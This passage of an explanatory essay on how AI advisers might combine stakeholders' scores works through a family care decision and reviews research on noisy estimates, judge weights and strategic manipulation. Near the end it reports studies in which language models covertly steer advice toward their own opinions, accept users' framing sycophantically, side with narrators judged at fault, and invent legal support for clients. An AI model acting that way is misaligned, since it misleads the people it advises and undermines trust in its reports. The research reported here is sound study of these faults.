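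Their guarantee weakens as the model's errors grow. Let $\beta$ be the largest error in a predicted rating, and $\delta$ the most by which the ratings of a generated statement can fall short. Let $\gamma$ be the fraction of the possible supporters that the generated statement is sure to attract, and $\mu$ a similar fraction for how fully the model uses its word limit. A group can then have a justified complaint only if its size is at least

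$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

times the usual requirement and its members' ratings fall short by more than $2\beta+\delta$. If $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 1, $\gamma$ is one half and $\mu$ is 1, the group must be twice the usual size and more than three rating levels worse off. That is a weak promise on a scale of six or seven levels. The true $\beta$ may also be well above 1, because it is the largest error, while the 0.93 in the abortion study was an average. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the $2\beta+\delta$, so better guarantees need better predictions.

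The PROSE system was tested on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o wrote the statements. It also supplied the ratings for the evaluation, from 1 to 6, using a different and more expensive prompt.

| Texts | PROSE | One statement per cluster | One direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control reviews, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 2.76 |
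| Birth control reviews, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 3.10 |
| Obesity drug reviews | 3.39 | 3.02 | 2.75 |
| Suggestions for Bowling Green | 3.54 | 2.79 | 3.06 |

Boehmer and colleagues also compared PROSE with a version that wrote five statements of any length. That version did worse on average, although its lists were two to three times longer, because five statements left some people with nothing they liked. But no reviewer or resident rated any of the statements, and GPT-4o may give higher ratings to text that it chose. A direct request that included none of the obesity reviews scored 3.15, higher than two methods that used the reviews (3.02 and 2.75), which suggests that the ratings partly depend on how plausible a statement sounds.

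PROSE took between 31 and 65 minutes per list, too slow for a conversation. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, aim for lists that a chatbot can assemble while answering. Their system keeps a large pool of simulated people. For each question, a model that needs little compute predicts where each person's answer would lie on a map of opinions, and the system then generates full answers for only a few of them.

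To choose those few, the system gives each simulated person one unit to spend. Circles grow around all the predicted viewpoints at the same rate. As soon as the people inside one circle have $n/k$ units left between them, the system selects the viewpoint at its centre and deducts that amount from them. With 1,000 people and ten places, $n/k$ is 100, so a close-knit group of 300 has enough units for three places.

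Kraiczy and colleagues tested lists of three to ten viewpoints on political questions and on posts from the Reddit forum where users judge who was at fault in a conflict. At every length, their method met its standard of proportionality more often than random selection or ordinary clustering. All three did worse as the lists grew, probably because longer lists must represent smaller groups, for which small prediction errors matter more. The tests checked whether the chosen viewpoints represented the simulated pool, not real people. For personal advice, a fair sample of forum users would also represent only onlookers, not the father and the brother.

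### Packages instead of menus

The discussion so far has assumed that each person needs only one good item on the list. But some sets are packages, meaning that all their items take effect together. A person's favourite item is then a poor guide to how well the whole package will serve them.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, choose packages of policies against harms from AI in the media. Members of the public had suggested the policies, 31 of them for political manipulation alone, which makes more than two billion possible packages. The score of a package combines three parts:

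$$F=\alpha M-\beta C+\gamma D$$

$M$ is the reduction in harm. To estimate it, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the whole package were in force, and another model, tuned to match ordinary people's judgments, rates how severe and widespread the harm still is. $C$ is the sum of the costs the researchers assigned to the policies, and $D$ is the public's average rating of those policies. A genetic algorithm searches for high-scoring packages by repeatedly combining and mutating good ones.

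| Weights on harm, cost and public rating | Average number of policies | Fall in severity (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| harm only | 11 | 1.76 |

The weights thus determine how many policies to adopt as well as which ones, and so does the choice between a total and an average. Barnett and colleagues averaged the public's ratings because a total would reward adding every policy. But an average favors smaller packages, because adding a policy rated below the average lowers it. The falls in severity come from stories that a model wrote, so they measure how effective a package sounds. Barnett and colleagues therefore offer the packages as a starting point for deliberation.

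*A knapsack for collective decision-making* (Ge, Böttcher and colleagues, 2024) takes a simpler approach to choosing public projects within a budget. It first combines the stakeholder groups' estimates of each project's value, for example by averaging them, counting Borda points or deferring to the group with the most relevant expertise, and then chooses the affordable set with the largest total value. In one illustration, the best set costs 12 of the 15 units available and is worth 30, while another that costs all 15 is worth 28.

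In the simulations, the chosen projects were better when there were many groups with moderately varied expertise, and when the method favoured the groups best placed to judge. These results apply to disagreements about facts, because in the model every project has one true value and differences between the groups are errors.

Scoring each project separately also ignores how the projects interact, which only a score for the whole package can reflect. If the father gives 6 to a stairlift, 6 to a ground-floor bedroom and 4 to weekly visits, the stairlift and the bedroom score highest. But a man who sleeps downstairs has little use for a stairlift, so either one combined with the visits would be a better package.

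### When the user picks from the list

Like the maximum-score rule, best-member scores suit suggestions that each relative can take up alone. They also suit a list of opening proposals, where each person wants to see something they would argue for. But the family will carry out only one plan for the father's care, so although {A, D} scores 25 points as a set, the plan they carry out will score only 18 or 16.

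The user is also the one talking to the adviser, and she may pick from the list herself. If she picks her own favourite, the six pairs give these results.

| Pair | Her choice | User, father, brother | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | 8, 8, 2 | **18** | 2 |
| A, C | C | 10, 1, 4 | 15 | 1 |
| A, D | A | 8, 8, 2 | **18** | 2 |
| B, C | C | 10, 1, 4 | 15 | 1 |
| B, D | B | 5, 7, 5 | 17 | **5** |
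| C, D | C | 10, 1, 4 | 15 | 1 |

The brother's score of 9 for D made {A, D} look fair, but that score never affects what happens to him. The pair with the highest minimum score is now {B, D}, which tied for last on the sum of best-member scores and failed local stability. Adding an option can also lower someone's score, which cannot happen under best-member scoring. If the adviser adds C to {A, B}, the user switches to C and her father's score falls from 8 to 1.

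An adviser that expects the user to choose alone should therefore judge a list by the option she is likely to pick. If the adviser knows all the scores and can predict her choice, no list can do better than the best single recommendation. The same is true if someone else chooses. If one of the three, selected at random, picked from {A, D}, the expected total would be 17.3, below the 18 from recommending A alone. A list is worth giving when the scores are uncertain, when the user knows something the adviser doesn't, or when the family will discuss the options before anyone decides.

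A discussion needs options that more than one person can accept, and best-member scoring tends to leave these out. With room for three options, it picks each person's favourite, giving {A, C, D}, and leaves out B, the paid carer, which would add nothing to the score because it is nobody's favourite. *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* also covers a version that counts each person's best few options instead of only the best one. If the adviser adds up each relative's two highest scores on the list, choosing the list with the highest minimum total gives {A, B, D}, with totals of 13 for the user, 15 for the father and 14 for the brother. Choosing by the sum of the totals still gives {A, C, D}, by 43 to 42.

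## Errors in scores estimated by language models

When an adviser estimates scores instead of asking for them, some estimates will be wrong. How much that matters depends on the rule used to combine the scores and the kind of error.

### Random errors

Suppose each estimate is the true score plus an independent error from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. When the adviser averages $n$ estimates, the errors partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the average's error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ points.

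The minimum doesn't benefit in this way, because the lowest estimate is likely to be one with a negative error. If all the true scores are equal, the lowest estimate is too low on average, and the highest is too high by the same amount.

| Stakeholders | Typical error in the average | Average shift in the minimum | Average shift in the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.56 | +0.56 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.85 | +0.85 |
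| 5 | 0.45 | −1.16 | +1.16 |
| 8 | 0.35 | −1.42 | +1.42 |

Maximin applied to noisy estimates undervalues balanced options, because the shift is largest when the true scores are equal. It should prefer an option scored (5, 5, 5) to one scored (4.5, 9, 9). With errors of this size, the lowest estimate averages 4.15 for the first option and about 4.5 for the second, because the person whose true score is 4.5 almost always has the lowest estimate. Maximin therefore picks the second option about 61% of the time. The maximum-score rule overvalues options that several people rate near the top. Option A, in which the father moves in with the user, has two 8s, and its highest estimate averages 8.56.

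A biased rule can still be reliable if its winner has a clear lead. The next table shows how often each rule would pick the right option for the family.

| Rule | Winner on the true scores | Chance of picking it from noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Maxsum | A | 56% |
| Maximin | B | 89% |
| Maximum-score rule | C | 70% |

Maxsum does worst here, although it is the rule that lets errors cancel. A leads B, the paid carer, by one point in total, and the error in that gap has a standard deviation of about 2.4. B leads by two points on the lowest score. Maxsum's mistakes are small, however, since picking B instead of A lowers the total by only one point out of 18.

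The option with the highest estimated score tends to be one that the model has overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of options. If three people truly like ten options equally, the highest estimated average will be about 0.9 points too high, and the highest estimate of any one person's score will be about 2 points too high.

### Errors that simulated stakeholders share

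One model usually plays all the simulated stakeholders, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the error in the average score is 0.82 for three stakeholders and 0.75 for eight, and it never falls below 0.71 however many personas the adviser adds. The shift in the minimum for three stakeholders shrinks from 0.85 to 0.60, because the part of the error that all the scores share doesn't change who has the lowest score.

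If a model overestimates every stakeholder's score for every option by one point, maxsum, maximin and the maximum-score rule still choose the same options as they would with the correct scores. If it overestimates only the scores for paid care by one point, B's total rises from 17 to 20 and maxsum switches to B. Asking the same model again won't reveal the error.

Simulated stakeholders may also resemble one another more than the real people do. Suppose each estimate falls halfway between the person's true score and the option's average. A's scores of (8, 8, 2) become (7, 7, 4). The total is still 18, so maxsum isn't affected, but the lowest score has doubled. An adviser that rejects any option with a score below 3 and then applies maxsum would pick B if it had the true scores. With the estimates it picks A, because they understate how much the brother dislikes it. Random noise lowers the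 minimum and pulling scores toward the average raises it, so an adviser can't correct the minimum without knowing which error is larger.

### How well models stand in for people

US agencies must invite public comments on proposed regulations, which record what real stakeholders said. In *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), five language models commented on the proposals in 558 cases. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim from a real commenter on the same proposal.

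When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies and least often with labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 47% of government claims and 26% of union claims. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with 68% of industry claims, its highest rate for any group, and 61% of union claims. Spangher and colleagues note that human commenters also agreed with unions relatively little, though more than the models did. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. Giving the models stakeholder personas changed their overall agreement with each group by only a few percentage points.

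The models were also less critical than the public, opposing a proposal outright in about 5% of their claims, compared with 30% of human claims. An adviser with this fault would overestimate the lowest scores and miss objections. The fault isn't universal, since the simulated stakeholders in Pluralistic Preference Optimization vetoed most of the replies they saw.

Describing a rater's background can make a model's estimates of their ratings less accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the ratings of 23 open models with those of 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. Without a description of the rater, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. When models trained to follow instructions were asked to answer as a Black rater, their ratings moved further from Black raters' real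 ones, especially on offensiveness. Black raters scored offensiveness 0.05 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' scores by 0.08. Women's ratings were close to the average, but asking for a woman's view raised the models' scores by 0.04. Versions of the same models without instruction training became more accurate for every racial and gender group when the rater was described.

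Other researchers found that simulated answers differ too little between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that groups whose real answers differ substantially often get very similar simulated answers. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and the results for racial groups were the least trustworthy. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the task, so an adviser can't assume that a persona prompt will always exaggerate a disagreement or always reduce it.

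Knowing which group a person belongs to may not help much in estimating that person's scores. When Barnett and colleagues asked members of the public to rate stories about harm from AI, agreement between raters averaged 0.07, where 1 would be perfect, so no single number could have represented the public's ratings.

More personal detail improves the estimates up to a point. A digital twin is a model that imitates one person using that person's answers to earlier questions. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the answers of the people they imitated. The twins were better at questions about the people themselves than at questions about their workplaces. If an adviser predicted the family's twelve scores with the same correlation, its typical error would be about 2.4 points even after the best possible rescaling, compared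 with the 1 point assumed earlier.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model can achieve a low average error by predicting what people usually answer, so a low error isn't evidence that it has captured an individual. Such a model would give the user's father a typical father's scores. Predicting what people will do seems harder than predicting what they will say. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), simulations scored 66 out of 100 for reproducing published findings about attitudes and 56 for findings about behaviour.

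### Judges whose weights drift

An adviser can skip the score table and ask a model to rate each option as a whole. That single rating must reflect both how well the option serves each person and how much each person counts. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings stay the same when only the wording changes.

In one study, researchers wrote 60 group travel plans, based on five real requests, for groups of two, three, five and eight travellers. A third of the plans were good, a third middling and a third poor. The researchers then made 55 variants of each plan, changing the presentation but not the itinerary or how well it met each traveller's needs. Some variants discussed the travellers in a different order or moved the passage about someone the plan served badly. Others changed the headings, formatting or phrasing. Three models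 scored every variant from 1 to 10, with settings meant to minimise randomness, and also scored each original five times.

In one plan, the travellers were a photographer who wanted quiet places, a person with limited mobility and a person in a hurry to see popular sights. Changing the order in which the plan discussed the travellers raised Gemini-3-Flash's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores for five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3.

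For the good and middling plans, the variance due to presentation rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.28 with five, then fell to 1.10 with eight. Scoring the same text repeatedly gave a variance of 0.42 with eight travellers, so presentation affected the scores more than the judges' randomness did. The scores for poor plans didn't become less stable in larger groups, probably because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

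Zheng and colleagues then compared several ways of scoring the good and middling plans. They used only Gemini, which always gave identical texts the same score.

| How the judge scored a plan | Variance, 2 travellers | Variance, 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Yes-or-no checklist | 1.10 | 2.22 |
| Fixed quality criteria | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| A score per traveller, with weights from the judge | 0.61 | 0.96 |
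| The same scores per traveller, with equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The last two rows use the same satisfaction scores, so the difference between them comes only from the judge's weights. To explain it, the paper splits the variance of a plan's score into parts. If the judge's weights for all $n$ stakeholders are equally unstable, the split is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2}_{\text{errors in satisfaction}}+\underbrace{\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_w^2\,V}_{\text{drifting weights}}+\text{a remainder}$$

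where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error in stakeholder $i$'s satisfaction score, $\sigma_w$ is the typical drift in a weight, and $V$ is the variance of the stakeholders' true satisfaction. If everyone is equally satisfied, $V$ is zero and drifting weights change nothing.

In the care example, a typical drift of 0.05 in each weight moves A's average score by about 0.3 and B's by about 0.1, because people disagree more about A. If the judge shifts six percentage points of weight from the user to the brother, A's average falls from 6.00 to 5.64. B's average stays at 5.67 because the user and the brother both score B at 5, so B moves ahead of A.

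Weight drift was a small part of the instability on average, accounting for only 2–7% of the variance. Zheng and colleagues could measure it only when Gemini stated its weights, because the weights behind a single overall score have to be inferred. Occasionally the effect was much larger. In one plan for five people, the judge moved weight from travellers with satisfaction scores of 6 and 8 to travellers with scores of 1 and 2, which lowered the plan's score by 0.69. With eight travellers, drift typically moved a score by 14% of the standard deviation among a plan's variants, and by 38% or more in the worst 5% of cases.

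Errors in estimated scores affect training. A common method generates several answers to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the errors are as large as the real differences between eight answers, an answer whose true score is one standard deviation from the average is pushed in the wrong direction about 14% of the time.

### Fixing the weights first

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, called DecompR, sets the weights before the judge sees any plan:

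1. A program reads the request and rates how hard each person is to satisfy, based on their firm requirements, their softer preferences and their conflicts with the others.
2. A formula turns these ratings into weights that add up to one. People who are harder to satisfy get more weight.
3. For each plan, the system scores each person's satisfaction separately. It checks facts and firm requirements with software where it can, and leaves softer preferences to a language model.
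4. A weighted sum combines the scores.

In the paper's illustration, three travellers have weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and a plan satisfies them at levels of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. The plan scores 0.72 with equal weights but only 0.55 with DecompR's, because it satisfies the most demanding traveller least. The designers give this traveller the most weight because they reason that he or she would otherwise sacrifice the most by joining the group. That moral judgment is debatable, and the weighting gives people a reason to present their wishes as requirements.

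With eight travellers, DecompR's weights reduced the variance from 0.96 to 0.75, while equal weights reduced it to 0.72. The reduction therefore comes from fixing the weights in advance, whatever their values.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a travel-planning model with DecompR and tested it on 650 new tasks. Its plans scored 7.07 for group utility, compared with 6.50 after training on overall scores and 6.17 before either kind of training. Fairness rose from 48.1 to 49.8 with DecompR but fell to 46.4 with overall scores. Fixed weights may not be the main cause of these gains, because DecompR also checks facts and scores each person separately, and they didn't train a version with equal weights. Their claim that the advantage over overall scoring grows on harder tasks holds for fairness, where it rises from 3% on easy tasks to 11% on hard ones, but not for utility, where it falls from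 11% to 6%.

### Taking the rule out of the model

*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the Social Choice Language Model, a system for public health programmes that goes further and lets the user choose the rule. The paper's example is the Indian maternal health programme mentioned earlier, which has to ration its phone calls. An organiser might ask the system to prioritise older women and women on low incomes. A language model writes 20 candidate formulas for allocating the calls. A separate component then scores each formula on each part of the request, treating the parts as stakeholders, and the user picks maxsum, maximin or the Nash product to combine the scores.

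The system has a guarantee for inaccurate scores. Suppose all true scores are positive, and every estimate $\hat s_i(a)$ is within a factor of $\alpha$ of the true score:

$$\alpha\,s_i(a)\ \le\ \hat s_i(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,s_i(a)$$

If each estimated score is within a factor of $\alpha$ of the true score, the chosen option achieves at least $\alpha^2$ of the best possible value under the user's rule. Scaling every score by a factor scales the total, the minimum and the geometric mean by the same factor, so each option's estimated overall value is also within a factor of $\alpha$ of its true value. The chosen option's true value is therefore at least $\alpha$ times its estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, which is at least $\alpha$ times the best option's true value. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the chosen option achieves at least 81% of the best possible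 value.

The proof doesn't assume independent errors, so it also covers shared ones. But its guarantee is weak when scores are low, and maximin compares options by their lowest scores. If a model estimates the father's score of 1 for the residential home as 2, $\alpha$ is at most 0.5 and the guarantee drops to 25%. The guarantee also doesn't strictly apply to the system's main experiments, because their simulator expresses scores as changes from the usual allocation, which can be negative.

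The researchers measured how much two prioritised groups gained or lost compared with an earlier system in which a language model chooses the formula itself. The tests were based on the programme's data, with simulated effects for the calls.

| Scores from | Rule | Sum of the two groups' changes | Smaller of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (model chooses) | unstated | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| simulator | maxsum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
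| simulator | Nash product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| simulator | maximin | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| language model | maxsum | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| language model | Nash product | −0.7% | −9.9% |
| language model | maximin | +8.2% | −1.6% |

The simulator's scores produced much better choices under every rule. Replacing the simulator with a language model that rated each formula from 1 to 5 lost much of the gain. With the language model's scores, only maximin beats the earlier system on both measures on these data, and the Nash product is worse on both, although Verma and colleagues write that this version still beats the baselines. Even with the simulator, maximin roughly halved the combined gain without helping the worse-off group. In the fully synthetic tests, maximin did help that group, whose average loss shrank from 2.3% to 1.2%.

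The separate rule also works better when requests are added. When the researchers told the earlier system not to disturb the allocation among other groups, its combined gain fell from 6.8% to −0.3% and the disturbance hardly changed. When they added the same request to the new system as another score, the gain rose from 13.1% to 15.4% and the disturbance fell by about two-thirds. The version that Verma and colleagues published in 2025 has the same guarantee and main results.

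### What separate scoring leaves unsolved

Keeping the scores separate from the rule that combines them stops the weights from changing between options and lets people check both, but it can't make the weights fair or the scores accurate. Averaging repeated estimates can't either, because it removes only random error. Zheng and colleagues point out that the average of many overall ratings converges on a rating that reflects the judge's usual weights, which may not be the ones the designer intended.

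Estimating each stakeholder's scores in a separate call to the model can reduce accuracy. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict which groups would gain or lose from 153 AI policies. One prompt covering all the groups scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate prompts, on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives gains and losses equal weight. Letting the separate agents read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. The result held for all three models tested, but the models are old, and another language model extracted the correct answers from expert analyses. An adviser can ask one model for the whole score table in a single call and still combine the scores with a fixed rule outside the model.

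Better scores seem to require data from real cases and people. Le and colleagues found that adding 16 worked examples of earlier policies usually improved the predictions, but richer descriptions of the groups made one model's predictions much worse. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, a small model trained on people's ratings of summaries matched human judgments better than many general language models did.

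For a family, the adviser can look for the estimate that most affects the choice and ask the person whose score it is. Maxsum picks A and maximin picks B partly because the adviser estimates the brother's score for A at 2. If his actual score is 6, both rules pick A, and if it is 0, both pick B.

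## Exaggerated scores and other manipulation

A stakeholder who knows the rule can deliberately report false scores. In the care example, the brother wants option D, in which the father moves in with him. Suppose he reports 10 for D and 0 for every other option, while the user and the father answer honestly.

| Option | User | Father | Brother's true score | Brother's report | Total | Lowest | Highest |
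|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: moves in with her | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| B: paid carer | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| C: residential home | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 0 | **10** |
| D: moves in with brother | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | **17** | **3** | **10** |

D now wins under maxsum. It also wins under maximin because it is the only option with a minimum score above zero. Under the maximum-score rule, it moves up to tie with C.

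He could be subtler under maximin, where he only needs to lower his score for B from 5 to 2. Under maxsum, he has to change three scores, raising D to 10 and lowering A to 0 and B to 4. Low scores have no effect under the maximum-score rule, so he can't eliminate C.

The user could get C in the same way under maxsum or maximin if the other two were honest. If all three exaggerate, A, C and D tie on 10 points under maxsum, and B, the compromise, gets none. Under maximin, all four options tie at 0.

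### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Changing the rule can't remove this problem entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved a theorem about rules that always pick a single winner from people's rankings, whatever those rankings are, without using chance. If at least three options can win and nobody can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for such false reports, without implying blame.

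Gibbard's proof covers any kind of ballot, including scores. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, someone will sometimes have no report that is best whatever the others do. The brother is in this position under maxsum, because his best report depends on the user's scores. Given her actual scores, he must score B below 5 to get D, or B will tie with D or beat it. If she had scored B at 3 and D at 0, D could not beat A. The best outcome he could get would then be B, and he would have to score it above 6.

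With only two options, each person's best strategy under maxsum is to give 10 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, though these are rarely their honest scores. If everyone does this, maxsum becomes a majority vote.

The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps the liar or how easily people can work out which lie to tell. Relatives who have argued about their father for months may know each other's scores quite well.

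### What the defences cost

Range normalisation stops the brother from getting D. His exaggerated scores become 1 for D and 0 for the rest, and A still wins by 1.71 to 1.43. But he can get B, which he also prefers to A, by raising his score for it from 5 to 7. Normalisation limits the spread of his scores, but he can still change where he places the options in between. It also discards information about who has most at stake.

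A budget of points can make exaggeration more effective. If each person has 20 points and divides them among the options in proportion to their true scores, A wins with 16.2 points and D gets 15.3. If the brother puts all 20 of his points on D, D wins by 26.3 to 14.2. A budget is a better defence when it covers many decisions, because points used on one are not available for the next, but a family facing one large decision doesn't get this benefit.

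Choosing by median score prevents some exaggeration from changing the result. The brother can't make D win, because its median is at most 4 whatever he reports, while A's is always 8. But he can make C win, which he likes slightly better than A, by raising his score for it from 4 to 9. This raises C's median by the same amount, and the father goes into the residential home. Medians have a drawback even when everyone is honest, since A would win just as easily if it were unbearable for the brother.

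The median can't be manipulated when the options lie along a line, as in the earlier example of hours of paid care. If the relatives' ideal amounts are 10, 14 and 30 hours a week, the median is 14, and the person who wants 30 can't raise it by asking for 60. The same request would raise the average from 18 to 28.

Drawing one person at random and adopting their favourite also removes any reason to lie. But the family would then have a one-in-three chance of choosing the residential home and no chance of choosing the paid carer. The expected total is 16.3, compared with 18 for A.

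Payments can give people a reason to score honestly while still selecting the option with the highest total score. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose a point is worth £100 to everyone. If the brother lied to get D, he would gain the equivalent of £700 but owe £900, because the others' combined score would fall from 16 to 7. If everyone is honest, he pays nothing, but the user pays £300 and the father £400 for the plan they prefer. The money has to leave the family, since anyone who expected a share might change their report to increase that share. Two people can also coordinate their reports to lower each other's payments. The mechanism also requires an exchange rate between points and pounds, which is hard to defend when some relatives are much richer than others.

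### Two groups and an averaging rule

The Moral Machine is a website that asks people which group a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million of these choices from 1.3 million people. The system represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the outcomes, averages the lists, and uses the average to decide new cases. A family adviser would do something similar if it averaged the relatives' views on how much cost, safety and company matter, then scored the care plans itself.

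Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this averaging as a game between a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and the groups' lists have the same overall length, so they differ only in direction. The angle $\varphi$ between them measures disagreement. At 0° the groups agree on every case, and at 180° they agree on none. If the minority is a share $\alpha$ of the population and everyone is honest, it wins a fraction $\theta/\varphi$ of the disputed cases, where

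$$\tan\theta=\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}$$

A minority of 30% wins a smaller share of disputes as the groups disagree more. It wins about 28% when the angle is 60°, 26% when it is 90° and 13% when it is 150°.

Strategic reporting makes this worse. The majority can always choose a false report that offsets the minority's and brings the average back to the majority's true weights. If the reports are stable, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its own, the majority wins every dispute. But stable reports don't always exist. With a 30% minority, for example, there are none once the angle reaches about 155°.

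Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group needn't coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. This is much harder to know about 1.3 million strangers than about two siblings and their father. For a large system, the result for honest reports is more worrying because it doesn't depend on anyone being strategic.

Two alternatives also have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight stops individuals from gaining by lying, but the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Using one randomly chosen person's weights gives the minority its proportional share, but economists have objected that such methods leave "too much to chance".

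### Adding stakeholders

Without changing his scores, the brother could also persuade the adviser to treat his household as two stakeholders with identical scores. The totals would then be 20 for A, 22 for B, 19 for C and 25 for D, so D would win under maxsum. Every option's minimum and maximum would stay the same. The median rule kept D from winning when he exaggerated, but D would win under it here. If the median of four scores is the midpoint of the middle two, D gets 6.5 and no other option gets more than 5.

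The second column would be legitimate if it stood for his wife and she agreed with his scores, since she would share her home with the father. Under maximin, he would instead need to add someone who gave B a low score, like the wife in the earlier example who disapproved of paid care.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways to manipulate AI systems meant to follow a society's combined values. Manipulators can target whose values count, how the system measures those values, or how it combines them. Designers can count only their allies, ask loaded questions, restrict the available answers, or group people as gerrymandered districts do. Once the system is in use, outsiders can discourage rivals from taking part, spread disinformation, or hack the system. If AI systems' own values counted, someone could mass-produce such systems by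 copying software.

Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include teaching ethics, so some manipulation, in his sense, is good. He argues that the standard for telling good manipulation from bad can't come from the combined values, because manipulation changes those values. He suggests, among other things, a hybrid system that mainly maximises people's experienced welfare and follows their combined values only where this reduces welfare only slightly. His survey draws mostly on elections and political violence, and he doesn't estimate how common any tactic would be in AI.

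An adviser that simulates its stakeholders can already copy them easily, since adding a persona takes only another prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept only three stakeholders in Pluralistic Preference Optimization, their training method based on simulated vetoes, partly to avoid sets in which some groups were over-represented.

### Writing the list of options

Whoever writes the list of options can influence the result even if all the scores are honest. To get D under maximin, the brother only has to keep the paid carer off the list. Under maxsum he has to leave out both A and B. When the rule normalises scores, adding a hopeless option can also change the winner.

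The brother could instead improve D. If he offers to drive the father to see his old friends every week, and the father's score for D rises from 4 to 7, D wins under maxsum with 19 points. The brother still gets the outcome he wants, but by making the plan better for the father.

People who only score the options can't easily add one that was left out. In a summary of the Moral Machine study, Feffer (2023) points out that a real car might be able to alert the pedestrians or use an emergency brake, but participants had to choose between the two outcomes on the screen.

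When a language model generates the list of options, it has this power. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. In some of its tests, a user describes a decision, leans towards one view and asks for help thinking it through. The study measures the stance of the replies, not the choice of options, but a model with such a leaning could also express it by leaving an option out. Users can dispute a bad reason more easily than they can notice a missing option. Pluralistic Preference Optimization gives the model even more control, because the model also chooses the stakeholders and casts their vetoes.

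### One account behind every score

When a model estimates the scores, the brother doesn't report any, so he can't falsify his own. But the model bases everyone's scores on the user's account. Suppose she prefers the residential home and mentions that her father "has always got on well with people his own age". If the model then estimates the father's score for the home at 5 instead of 1, C wins under maxsum with 19 points. If she adds that her brother resents paying for carers, and the brother's estimated score for B falls to 3, C wins under maximin as well. The user can therefore shift everyone's scores, whereas a dishonest voter can falsify only her own, and the user may do this without lying or intending to.

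Models tend to accept the user's account. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the assumptions in the user's question in 90% of replies, while human advisers did so in 60%. The models also sided with the person telling the story in 42% of the cases where Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong.

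Newer models still have this fault. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 conflicts, each told once from either side. DeepSeek told both narrators they were not at fault in 43% of the conflicts through its consumer app and in 82.3% through its developer interface. Across the models and the other measures of sycophancy, though, the apps were generally more sycophantic, so tests through developer interfaces can overstate or understate the sycophancy that ordinary users encounter.

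The problem also occurs where the facts are on record. *DLawBench* (2026) compares models' legal consultations with court records and finds that models can base their analysis on a client's version of events and even invent legal support for it.

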